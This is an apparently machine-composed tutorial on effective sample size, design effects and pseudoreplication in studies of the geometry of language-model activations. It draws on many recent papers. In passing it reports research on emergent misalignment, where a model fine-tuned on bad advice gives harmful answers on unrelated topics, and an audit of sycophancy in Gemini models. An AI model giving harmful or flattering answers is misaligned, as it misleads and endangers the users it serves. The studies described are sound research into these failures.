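# Effective sample size and power analysis for dimension and curvature claims about neural activations

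## How activations are sampled and what is claimed about their shape

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, record these lists and treat each one as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of axes. They then describe the shape the points form, for example that they stay close to a flat sheet of a few dimensions or follow a curve.

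A reported dimension or curvature is an estimate from a sample of activations. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. Power analysis, ideally done before anyone collects data, estimates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. Both matter here because a handful of prompts can yield millions of points, and points from the same prompt resemble one another.

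Researchers study these shapes because they may be part of how a model computes. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B to arrange its internal representations of numbers on circles, without training it on correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3% on questions such as which month comes four months after June. Ordinary training on the answers raised accuracy to about the same level (71.9%). Copying the trained model's circles into the original model had almost no effect, though, so the circles can't be the whole mechanism.

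### From a prompt to a path of states

A *state* is the activation at one layer for one token. It is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that specifies a point. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) examines two open models, GPT-2 XL, whose states have 1,600 entries, and Pythia-2.8B, whose states have 2,560. The states are taken from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They have the same number of entries at every layer, which makes comparisons between layers more reliable, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) notes.

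A model generates an answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one to add to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* that a prompt has exactly one answer at temperature 0, because the rule always takes the most probable token, but a distribution of answers at any higher temperature. One generated answer, together with the states behind it, is a *chain*. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is not enough to understand what influences what in a model's reasoning, and that researchers should resample.

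In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), the model first generates an answer. The researchers then run the prompt and answer through the model once more and save the final-layer state at the last prompt token and at every generated token. An answer of *T* tokens gives *T* + 1 ordered states, which form a path through activation space when joined.

Every state on that path depends on the tokens before it, and all chains from one prompt begin with the same text. The data are therefore nested, with tokens inside chains and chains inside prompts. For example, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 chains per question in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. Prompts can also share a source. Todd and colleagues built all 1,074 prompts for the months task by filling different months and numbers into one sentence template.

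An experiment by Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, shows how much a shared source can matter. They recorded one state for each of 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and used an algorithm to sort the states into groups. When five worked examples from the same subject preceded each question, an early layer of Llama3-8b gave 77 groups, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the states came from a single subject. This is probably partly because questions in a subject shared the same examples. Without the examples, the groups matched the subjects much less closely, scoring below 0.27 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.82 with them.

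The sampling level above prompts is the *model run*, which is one training run with its own random seed. In one of their experiments, King and colleagues trained three small models per condition, each from a different seed. A study of a single downloaded model has one model run, however many chains it samples.

### Fifty prompts, three million states

The running example from here on is an invented study with *K* = 50 prompts, *M* = 200 chains per prompt and *T* = 300 tokens per chain, all recorded at one layer. It has 50 × 200 = 10,000 chains and 10,000 × 300 = 3,000,000 states. Its sample size could be counted in prompts, chains or states.

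The number of independent observations depends on how much of the variance lies between prompts. Suppose an analyst computes one number per chain, with three chains for each of two prompts. If one prompt gives 10, 10, 10 and the other gives 20, 20, 20, all the variance is between prompts, and the analyst has only two independent observations because the second and third chains repeat the first. If each prompt instead gives 10, 20, 30, all the variance is within prompts, and knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the value. Real data fall between these cases. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts.

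The same reasoning applies to tokens within a chain. If the prompts in the running example are independent draws, the effective sample size for a plain average is between 50 and 3 million.

A study by He and colleagues gives some idea of how much can depend on the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a state as input, to predict whether a chain would end in the correct answer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a correct chain gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average AUROC over four models was 0.68 when they compared chains across questions and 0.55 when they compared only chains from the same question. On a logical deduction task, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.52.

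Much of what the probes had picked up, then, was probably which questions were easy. But for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC barely changed on GSM8K (0.63 to 0.62), though it dropped on the other two benchmarks. AUROC is not a variance share and can't be converted into ρ, but the spread of results is a reason not to borrow a value of ρ from another model or dataset.

### What researchers say about the shape

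Claims about shape concern linear dimension, local intrinsic dimension or curvature. A circle drawn on a tilted sheet of paper in a room shows how the three differ.

**Linear dimension** is the number of independent directions the points spread along. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in three-dimensional space have variances of ½, ½ and 0, because the circle lies in a plane.

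Two summaries of such a list recur in this report. The first, d95, counts the components needed to cover 95% of the variance. For the circle it is 2, because one component covers only half. The second, the participation ratio, divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, which for the circle gives 1² / (¼ + ¼) = 2. The two can differ for other shapes, so a reported "dimension" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. With eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, for example, the first two components cover 90% of the variance, so d95 is 3, while the participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5.

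Masoomi and colleagues use the same count as d95, but with an adjustable percentage, and compute it separately for each chain. In tests of three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 86 mathematics problems, harder problems produced chains of higher dimension.

Sample size also sets an upper limit on any linear dimension. *N* points in a space of more than *N* dimensions always fit in a flat subspace of *N* − 1 dimensions (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*). If the analyst in the running example averages the states of each prompt, the 50 averages vary along at most 49 directions, however many chains are sampled per prompt.

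**Local intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on the shape. For the circle it is 1, because a single angle is enough, even though the circle takes up two linear dimensions. Estimators usually work from distances to nearest neighbours. When the radius of a small search region doubles, the number of points inside it roughly doubles on a thin curve, quadruples on a sheet, and grows eightfold in a solid, so estimators can infer the dimension from the rate of growth.

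In language models, the linear and local dimensions of activations can differ widely, because a surface with few coordinates can bend through many directions. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) found a linear dimension of about 60 and a local dimension of about 10 in representations of text. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports local dimensions that often settle below ten as a model generates an answer. Joshi and colleagues used only the last token of multiple-choice prompts in 28 models, and found that the dimension rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell.

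These studies do not all measure the same point cloud. Ma and colleagues estimate dimension within a single chain, then combine the estimates across prompts. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, pool states from the successive steps of GSM8K answers and search the whole pool for each state's neighbours.

Binnie and colleagues note in their survey that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through all of them. Only the distribution behind the points has one. The survey sets up the estimation problem for independent draws from that distribution, but successive states along a chain are not independent.

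**Curvature** can refer to a path or to a surface. For a path, the usual measure is the *turning angle* between one step and the next, which is 0° when the path is straight. This angle depends on the length of the steps as well as on the underlying shape. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle make a path that turns 30° at every point (the cosine is 0.87). With 24 points the turn is 15°, although the circle's own curvature, one divided by its radius, is the same. A path can also have large turning angles on a flat surface if it zigzags.

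King and colleagues averaged three recent turning angles before each token and correlated the average with the model's uncertainty about what comes next. The correlation peaked at roughly 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. The effect is small, but it recurred in both models and both datasets.

Reasoning models often generate more tokens on harder problems, which can complicate comparisons of paths. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) therefore treats a correction for length as a precondition for this kind of analysis. After this correction, harder programming problems were associated with more direct paths in reasoning-trained models than in comparable models without that training. The running example avoids the issue by giving every chain 300 tokens.

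*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) makes all three kinds of claim in studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The researchers averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a curve of intrinsic dimension 1, the curve bends sharply, and six principal components hold 95% of its variance. The researchers also changed where the model broke the line by altering states inside the subspace spanned by those components, which is a kind of evidence that sampling more tokens cannot provide.

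### Standard error and power

Suppose we repeated the running example many times, each time with fresh prompts and chains. The estimates would vary a little, and their standard deviation is the *standard error* of the estimate. For an average of *n* independent observations, the standard error is the standard deviation of one observation divided by √*n*.

If each observation has a standard deviation of 1 and all 3 million states were independent, the standard error would be 1/√3,000,000, or about 0.0006. If only the 10,000 chains were independent, it would be 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If the 200 chains from each prompt were identical, only the 50 prompts would count, and the standard error would be 1/√50, or about 0.14. The largest figure is about 245 times the smallest, for the same data. The design effect, derived in a later section, determines where a given study falls between these extremes.

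*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 and the analyst reports a finding when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% threshold. An analyst who counts chains would expect the effect to be ten standard errors from zero and detection to be almost certain. If only the prompts count, the standard error is 0.141 and the effect is 0.1/0.141 = 0.71 standard errors from zero. Under the normal approximation, the chance that the estimate passes the threshold on either side is about 11%. A null result from such a study would be very weak evidence about whether the effect exists.

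Studies in this field don't always plan this way. Ma and colleagues report that they used no statistical method to set their sample size in advance, although they computed most of their intervals by resampling whole prompts.

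## Choosing what counts as one observation

What counts as one observation depends on the claim. Suppose the analyst in the running example averages the turning angles within each chain, then averages over chains. The analyst could use the result to describe the model's answers to one prompt, to these 50 prompts, or to new prompts of the same kind, or to describe the answers of models trained the same way.

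The unit of observation depends on what would be new if someone repeated the study, and the study needs many of whatever would be new. If the claim is about one prompt, or about these 50 prompts, only the chains would be new. If the claim is about prompts of this kind, the 50 prompts would also be new. If it is about a way of training, the repeat would also need a newly trained model.

In a made-up example, the chain averages have a total variance of 1. Of this, 0.5 is between chains that share a prompt and a model run, 0.3 is between prompts, and 0.1 is between model runs. The remaining 0.1 comes from particular pairings of prompt and run, such as a prompt on which one run's paths bend unusually sharply and another's don't. A study with one model run can't separate this pairing variance from the variance between prompts, so the two add up to a between-prompt variance of 0.4.

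| Claim about | New in a repetition | Number in the running example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Chains | 200 chains | √(0.5/200) = 0.050 |
| These 50 prompts | Chains | 10,000 chains | √(0.5/10,000) = 0.007 |
| New prompts of the same kind | Prompts, chains | 50 prompts | √(0.4/50 + 0.5/10,000) = 0.090 |
| Models trained this way | Model runs, prompts, chains | 1 model run | √(0.1/1 + 0.4/50 + 0.5/10,000) = 0.329 |

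The last standard error is about 46 times the second, though both are for the same average of the same 10,000 chains. It is also the only one the analyst can't estimate from the data, because a single model run gives no information about how runs differ.

### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named the mistake of counting the wrong unit. His main example concerns how fast maple leaves rot at the bottom of a lake. A researcher leaves eight mesh bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre deep and eight at one spot 10 metres deep, collects them after a month, and finds a significant difference. The test is a valid comparison of the two spots, but it gives no evidence about the two depths, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. In a study of depth, the locations are the experimental units, and the bags only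 serve to measure the rate of decay at each one.

Chains correspond to the bags and prompts to the locations. If a researcher samples 200 chains from one easy problem and 200 from one hard problem, a significant difference in curvature is evidence that those two problems differ, but concluding that hard problems in general produce more curved paths would be pseudoreplication.

Hurlbert found the mistake in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. He argued that the mistake lies in combining a design with an analysis that doesn't suit the hypothesis, so the same data can be adequate for a narrower claim. Two decades later, in a reply to critics, he added that valid tests exist for some types of experiment without replicated treatments.

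Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worries about dependent samples and about mismatched scope both come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Whether samples are independent does depend on the population as well as the data. Two chains sampled separately from the same prompt are independent once that prompt is fixed, and are correlated only relative to a wider population of prompts. This is a reason to state the population, but it doesn't remove the large gap between the second and third rows of the table.

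### Fixed and random prompts

Psychologists who study language had the same problem with words. They would test many participants on one list of words and account for differences between participants, but not for differences between words. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper of that name. An effect is *fixed* if every repetition of the study would use the same items, and *random* if each repetition would draw new ones. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that researchers have to treat words and sentences as random because there are too many possible ones to handle any other way. Prompts are sentences or longer texts, so the same argument applies to them.

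In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that treated only participants or only items as random. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Making comparisons within each prompt cancels differences between prompts, but it doesn't make the chain the unit of observation. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) shows why with an example. On each of 28 days, a pet-food company serves one cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening. This gives 56 measured meals, but from only seven cats. Because each cat eats both recipes, the analyst can subtract its general appetite. But cats may also differ in which recipe they prefer, and seven cats provide only seven preferences. To learn what the average cat likes, the company has to compare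 the average preference with the variation in preference between cats.

Suppose the analyst in the running example compares correct and incorrect chains from the same prompt. The incorrect chains might turn 10° more than the correct ones on one prompt and 5° less on another. For a claim about new prompts, the sample is then the 50 differences, one per prompt. Barr and colleagues found that when an effect varies between participants, statistical models that give each participant a separate baseline but assume the same effect for everyone can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates. A model with a separate baseline for each prompt and one shared effect has the same risk.

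### When the prompts are the whole population

Researchers can also adjust for clustering when they shouldn't. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision should depend on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, and that correlation within clusters isn't by itself a reason to adjust. Economists often have data from every cluster they care about, such as all the US states, so they have no unseen clusters to generalise to.

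Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) illustrate the point in an earlier version of the paper with a simulated population of 100 clusters. The treatment has an effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the rest, so its average effect is zero. They randomly assigned the treatment to individuals, randomly sampled 1% of the population, which gave roughly 1,000 people from every cluster, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals were far too wide.

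The same reasoning applies to a researcher who cares about 50 particular prompts, such as a fixed set of questions that a company asks each new version of its model. The chains are then the sample, and 0.007 is the right standard error. With 0.090, the researcher could miss differences that the data can establish.

A researcher who counts each chain as an observation has to accept a narrower claim. They can report the average turning angle on these 50 prompts with a tight interval, but they can't call the result a property of "mathematics problems" or of "how the model reasons", or expect the same value from a fifty-first prompt. A small p-value computed from chains accounts for chance in the sampling of answers, but not in the choice of questions. The restriction should apply to a paper's title and abstract as well as its methods section.

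Some cases fall in between. Suppose the 50 prompts are a random half of a benchmark of 100 and the claim is about the benchmark. Standard sampling theory multiplies the between-prompt part of the variance by the fraction of prompts left out, which gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.4/50 + 0.5/10,000) = 0.064. If the benchmark had 1,000 prompts, the fraction would be 0.95 and the standard error 0.087, almost the same as for an unlimited supply of prompts.

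Even with a fixed set of prompts, chains are the wrong unit if the researcher assigns treatments to whole prompts. Say a researcher picks 25 of the 50 prompts at random, adds to them an instruction to check the answer, and compares the two halves. A different random split would give a different result even with unlimited chains. Abadie and colleagues show that assigning treatments by cluster calls for clustered standard errors. Adding the instruction to half the chains of every prompt avoids the problem.

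Treatment can also depend only partly on the cluster. Abadie and colleagues used census data on 2.6 million people to estimate the difference in earnings between people with and without some college education. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their own method, which accounts for every state being in the data, gave 0.0035.

### Several model runs, one set of prompts

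In a *crossed* design, every model run uses the same prompts. This makes comparisons between runs more precise, because any effect a prompt has equally on both runs cancels in the difference. For example, we can use the variances from the table to compare two particular runs, each with 50 prompts and 200 chains per prompt. If both runs use the same prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1/50 + 2 × 0.5/10,000) = 0.064. If each run has its own 50 prompts, it is √(2 × 0.4/50 + 2 × 0.5/10,000) = 0.127, about twice as large.

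In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) used a crossed design to compare four open models on the same passages. Attention heads are the components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and retrieval heads are those that copy a needed fact from far back in the text. To find them, Bayram hid a sentence containing a random passphrase in pages from old books and asked each model for the passphrase. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a passage that fits one model's length limit may be too long for another. Bayram kept only the passages that fitted all four.

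Because the four models received identical inputs, a difference between them can't come from the passages. It could come from the architecture, the training data or the tokenizer, since the models differ in several of these at once, and Bayram notes that four models can't isolate the cause. The models also aren't four runs of one training recipe, so comparing them can't show how much would change with a new random seed.

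That requires repeated runs. With *R* runs that each answer all *K* prompts with *M* chains per prompt, the variance of the overall average is

0.3/*K* + 0.1/*R* + 0.1/(*KR*) + 0.5/(*KRM*).

When *R* is 1, the second term stays at 0.1 no matter how many prompts or chains the researcher adds, so the standard error can't fall below √0.1, or about 0.32. Spreading the same 10,000 chains over five runs, with 40 chains per prompt in each, lowers the standard error from 0.33 to 0.16. An interval for such a study must account for the sampling of both prompts and runs, as the two-way bootstrap does.

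A researcher who downloads one trained model can describe it in great detail but can't tell which of its features depend on the random seed. If its activations lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, a second training run with a different seed might give eight or fifteen dimensions, and data from the first run can't show whether it would.

### Paraphrases and shared templates

Prompts can themselves be clustered. Suppose the 50 prompts are really 10 problems, each in five wordings, and that the between-prompt variance of 0.4 splits into 0.3 between problems and 0.1 between wordings of the same problem. For a claim about new problems, the standard error is √(0.3/10 + 0.1/50 + 0.5/10,000) = 0.179, twice the 0.090 that 50 unrelated prompts would give. Adding more wordings of the same 10 problems would not reduce the 0.3/10 term.

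The same applies to Hurlbert's leaf bags. A researcher can place eight bags singly, in pairs or in fours, which gives eight, four or two locations.

A shared template is the extreme case, because all the prompts form one cluster. Every passphrase in Bayram's task appears in the same sentence, and the months questions of Todd and colleagues also share a template. A researcher can use such prompts to test whether a result holds across passphrases or months, but needs several templates to test whether it holds when the prompt is worded differently.

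The largest available cluster isn't always the best choice, because clustering at too high a level makes intervals needlessly wide (Abadie and colleagues, 2017). A reasonable rule is to cluster at the highest level at which the claim extends beyond the sample. If the claim is only about questions in the months template, for example, the template can stay fixed. Correlations in the data can't determine the right level, so the researcher has to know and report how the prompts were created.

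### Stating the unit for each measurement

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) is unusually explicit about units of observation. Nadaf studied why a model trained on a narrow set of bad advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics, and found a small subspace in the activations of the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that seems to carry this behaviour. Removing the subspace throughout that training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

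One set of measurements uses 195 test items, each a question with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The items cover only 75 distinct questions, because many repeat a question with a new pair of answers. Nadaf averages the measurements within each question and treats the 75 averages as the sample. If the repeats added no information, treating all 195 items as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √(195/75), or about 1.6. A stricter set excludes questions close to the topics of the bad advice, and has 134 items but only 52 distinct questions.

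For the main tests of behaviour, a second model judged 700 answers per condition to 83 questions, the same 75 plus 8 standard ones. Because the question sets overlap, Nadaf doesn't add their sizes or count agreement between two measurements as an independent replication.

The choice of unit can change the estimate as well as its interval. In one experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model and got a misalignment rate of 0.454 when every question had equal weight, and 0.504 when every answer did. The 8 standard questions received 50 answers each and the other 75 only 4 each, so the 8 supplied 400 of the 700 answers, or 57%, before exclusions. Including answers on topics close to the original bad advice raised the per-answer rate to 0.583. Misalignment grew with the strength of the intervention under all three ways of counting.

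Nadaf reports one exception to the rule. In the experiments on mixing several kinds of bad advice, the rates come from 670 individual answers and the intervals from 52 questions, because the judgments of individual answers were not kept.

The selection favoured questions that readily drew misaligned answers, so the 75 don't represent questions in general. Some experiments repeat the extra training with three seeds, but every one starts from the same base model. The seeds can therefore show how much the extra training varies, but not whether another base model would contain the same subspace.

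Attention heads can cluster, as prompts do. Bayram also tested whether retrieval heads differ from other heads in the size of their query weights, which help determine what a head attends to. In LLaMA-2-7B, 42 of the 1,024 heads were retrieval heads, and their query weights were on average 0.47 standard deviations larger than those of the other heads. If heads were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about √(1/42 + 1/982) = 0.16, so the difference would be about three standard errors from zero, with a p-value near 0.003.

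Heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, and Bayram treats them as dependent. The test shuffles the "retrieval" labels among the heads within each layer 10,000 times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. Each layer keeps its original number of retrieval heads, so differences between layers can't be mistaken for an effect. For LLaMA-2-7B the p-value was 0.43, which suggests that the apparent effect came largely from which layers the retrieval heads were in. OLMo-2-7B had a nearly identical difference of 0.50, but its p-value was 0.0001.

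## Effective sample size for an average

For a claim about new prompts, the running example has 50 units of observation. But its 200 chains per prompt give a more precise estimate of each prompt's average than one chain would. How much this improves the estimate of the overall average depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ.

### The design effect

Suppose the analyst has one number per chain, with variance σ². Each number is the sum of a part shared by all chains from the same prompt, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to the chain, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Two chains from the same prompt have only the first part in common, so the covariance between their numbers is ρσ².

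The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances of its terms. For *M* chains from one prompt, that means *M* variances of σ² and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of ρσ², since each pair counts twice. Dividing the total by *M*² gives the variance of the average:

[*M*σ² + *M*(*M* − 1)ρσ²] / *M*² = (σ²/*M*) × [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ].

If the chains were independent, the variance would be σ²/*M*, so the last factor, 1 + (*M* − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Averaging over *K* independent prompts divides the variance by *K* and leaves this factor unchanged. The effective sample size is therefore *KM* / [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ].

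If ρ is 0.3 in the running example, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, and the 10,000 chains are equivalent to about 165 independent ones. Treating all 10,000 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √60.7, or about 7.8.

Sampling more chains per prompt would barely help. It averages out the variation specific to each chain but not the variation specific to each prompt, so the effective sample size can never exceed *K*/ρ. The table gives its value for 50 prompts.

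| ρ | 10 chains per prompt | 200 chains per prompt | Ceiling, *K*/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 3,344 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 263 | 478 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 165 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 83 | 83 |

Even a ρ of 0.01 cuts the effective sample size to a third of the 10,000 chains, because the formula multiplies ρ by 199. At a ρ of 0.3, 21 chains per prompt are enough to reach 90% of the ceiling.

### Estimating ρ

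A one-way analysis of variance estimates ρ by comparing the spread between prompts with the spread within them. It uses two mean squares:

- *B*, between prompts: *M* times the sum of the squared differences between each prompt's average and the overall average, divided by *K* − 1.
- *W*, within prompts: the sum of the squared differences between each chain and its prompt's average, divided by *K*(*M* − 1).

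The expected value of *W* is the within-prompt variance. The expected value of *B* is the within-prompt variance plus *M* times the between-prompt variance, so (*B* − *W*)/*M* estimates the between-prompt variance. The estimate of ρ is (*F* − 1)/(*F* + *M* − 1), where *F* = *B*/*W*.

For example, suppose three prompts have three chains each, with values of 10, 12, 14 for the first prompt, 13, 15, 17 for the second and 16, 18, 20 for the third. The prompt averages are 12, 15 and 18, so *B* = 3 × (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 27. Each prompt contributes 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 to the within-prompt sum, so *W* = 24/6 = 4. Then *F* = 6.75, and the estimate of ρ is 5.75/8.75 = 0.66.

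Three prompts are too few to support that estimate, though. If the prompt and chain parts follow normal distributions, we can compute a 95% interval by dividing *F* by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the *F* distribution with *K* − 1 and *K*(*M* − 1) degrees of freedom, then putting each result into the same formula. Here those points are 7.26 and 0.025, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.99, which covers almost every possible value.

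An estimate of 0.3 from the running example would have an interval of about 0.23 to 0.40, so the effective sample size could be from about 124 to 215. With 10 prompts, the interval would be 0.17 to 0.59. Extra chains would not narrow either interval much, because the uncertainty comes from the number of prompts.

The estimate can also be negative, when the prompt averages happen to lie closer together than expected from the spread within prompts. Analysts usually report zero in that case, but a reported zero doesn't justify assuming a design effect of 1. For planning, it is safer to use the upper end of the interval.

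Calculating the standard error of an existing study doesn't require ρ. If every prompt has the same number of chains, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 50 prompt averages divided by √50, because the spread of those averages already includes variation between prompts and variation between chains from the same prompt. ρ is mainly useful for predicting how precise a different design would be.

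For activation vectors, the same calculation uses squared distances in place of squared differences. The result is the average of the coordinates' ρ values, weighted by their variances. If one coordinate has a variance of 9 and a ρ of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and a ρ of 0.9, the combined ρ is (0.9 + 0.9)/10 = 0.18. The running example would then have an effective sample size of about 272 for the vector as a whole, but only about 56 for the second coordinate.

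A few very large coordinates can dominate such a calculation. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) dealt with this in five language models by clipping each layer's activations at their 5th and 95th percentiles.

### Unequal numbers of chains

Real studies often end up with more chains for some prompts than for others. If prompt *k* has *M*ₖ chains and *N* is the total, adding up the variances and covariances as before gives a design effect of

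1 + (Σ*M*ₖ²/*N* − 1)ρ.

When cluster sizes differ, Σ*M*ₖ²/*N* replaces *M*. It is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen chain belongs to, and it is larger than the ordinary average cluster size. Suppose 25 of the 50 prompts have 40 chains each and the other 25 have 360 each. The total is still 10,000 chains, but Σ*M*ₖ²/*N* is 328, the design effect at a ρ of 0.3 is 99.1, and the effective sample size falls from 165 to 101.

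Most of this loss occurs because the plain average over chains gives the larger prompts nine times the weight of the smaller ones. If the analyst averages within each prompt and then weights the prompts equally, the variance is [0.3 + 0.7 × (1/40 + 1/360)/2]/50 = 0.0062, in units of σ², and the effective sample size rises back to 161. The two averages estimate different quantities if the number of chains is related to the values, as it was in Nadaf's misalignment rates, so the analyst should choose between them before seeing the results.

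The estimate of ρ also needs a correction. In the formula (*F* − 1)/(*F* + *M* − 1), *M* becomes (*N* − Σ*M*ₖ²/*N*)/(*K* − 1), which is 197 in this example.

### Two measured cases

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited sycophancy, meaning pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy, in eight variants of Google's Gemini models. Each variant answered 350 prompts under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer reasoning procedure. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored the answers from 1 to 5 and was also one of the eight variants. The design called for 24 answers per prompt, or 8,400 in all. Re-runs of some combinations of prompt, variant and condition brought the total to 8,830, and 87 combinations appear five times each.

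Keough's main tests treat the answers as independent, but the paper also reports the effect of clustering by prompt. The ρ for prompts is 0.171 and the design effect is 5.15, so the 8,830 answers have an effective sample size of about 1,716, and the published intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. The formula for equal clusters gives almost the same design effect, 1 + (25.2 − 1) × 0.171 = 5.14. Collecting more answers to these 350 prompts could not raise the effective sample size above 350/0.171, or about 2,050.

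This ρ is probably lower than it would be within a single condition. The average score was 2.21 with no added instruction, 1.16 with the short instruction and 1.42 with the long one. These differences account for roughly 0.20 of the total variance of 0.98, and that 0.20 all counts as variance within prompts. Removing it would raise ρ to about 0.21 if nothing else changed.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) is closer to the running example because it samples one model repeatedly on the same input. Zhang and Martinez asked seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times at temperature 0.7, under three versions of the judging prompt.

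They estimated the design effect by comparing how much the share of "yes" verdicts varied between items with how much it would vary if the ten verdicts were independent. They did this separately for items with correct and incorrect answers, so that the difference between those groups would not inflate ρ. For Qwen3-1.7B, the design effect under the standard prompt was 5.53, so ρ is (5.53 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.503 and ten verdicts are equivalent to 10/5.53 = 1.81 independent ones.

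That was the best case on the main set of 150 items. Across all seven models and three prompts, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 under the standard prompt, the formula predicts that going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective sample size only from 1.116 to 1.123. Larger models did not have noticeably lower correlations. In one condition the models also rated each item's difficulty, but adjusting for that rating removed at most 35% of the excess variance.

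Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model, which ignores the correlation by assuming independent verdicts, in 42 settings that included a harder set of items. In all 42, the model's 95% interval for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers missed the rate based on human labels. With a parameter added for the correlation, the interval contained that rate in 31 of the 35 settings where judges accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones.

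Both studies scored a model's behaviour, and ρ could be quite different for activations from the same answers. For activations, ρ also depends on the position in the chain. At the last prompt token the model has not yet sampled anything, so all 200 chains from a prompt have the same state. ρ is therefore 1 there, and 10,000 recorded states contain only 50 distinct vectors. ρ probably falls as the answers diverge.

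### Tokens along a chain

States within a chain don't all have the same correlation with one another, because neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones. The correlation between states *k* tokens apart is the *autocorrelation* at lag *k*, or *r*ₖ. A chain of *T* tokens contains *T* − *k* pairs at lag *k*, so the variance of its average is

(σ²/*T*) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*T*) *r*ₖ], summed over lags 1 to *T* − 1.

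If the autocorrelation dies out within a small part of the chain, the weights 1 − *k*/*T* are close to 1 wherever *r*ₖ matters. The effective number of tokens is then

*T* / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations).

Suppose the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.9 and the decay is geometric, so that *r*ₖ = 0.9ᵏ. The autocorrelations sum to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, and 300 tokens have an effective sample size of 300/19, or about 16. Keeping the exact weights changes the denominator to 18.4, which still gives about 16.

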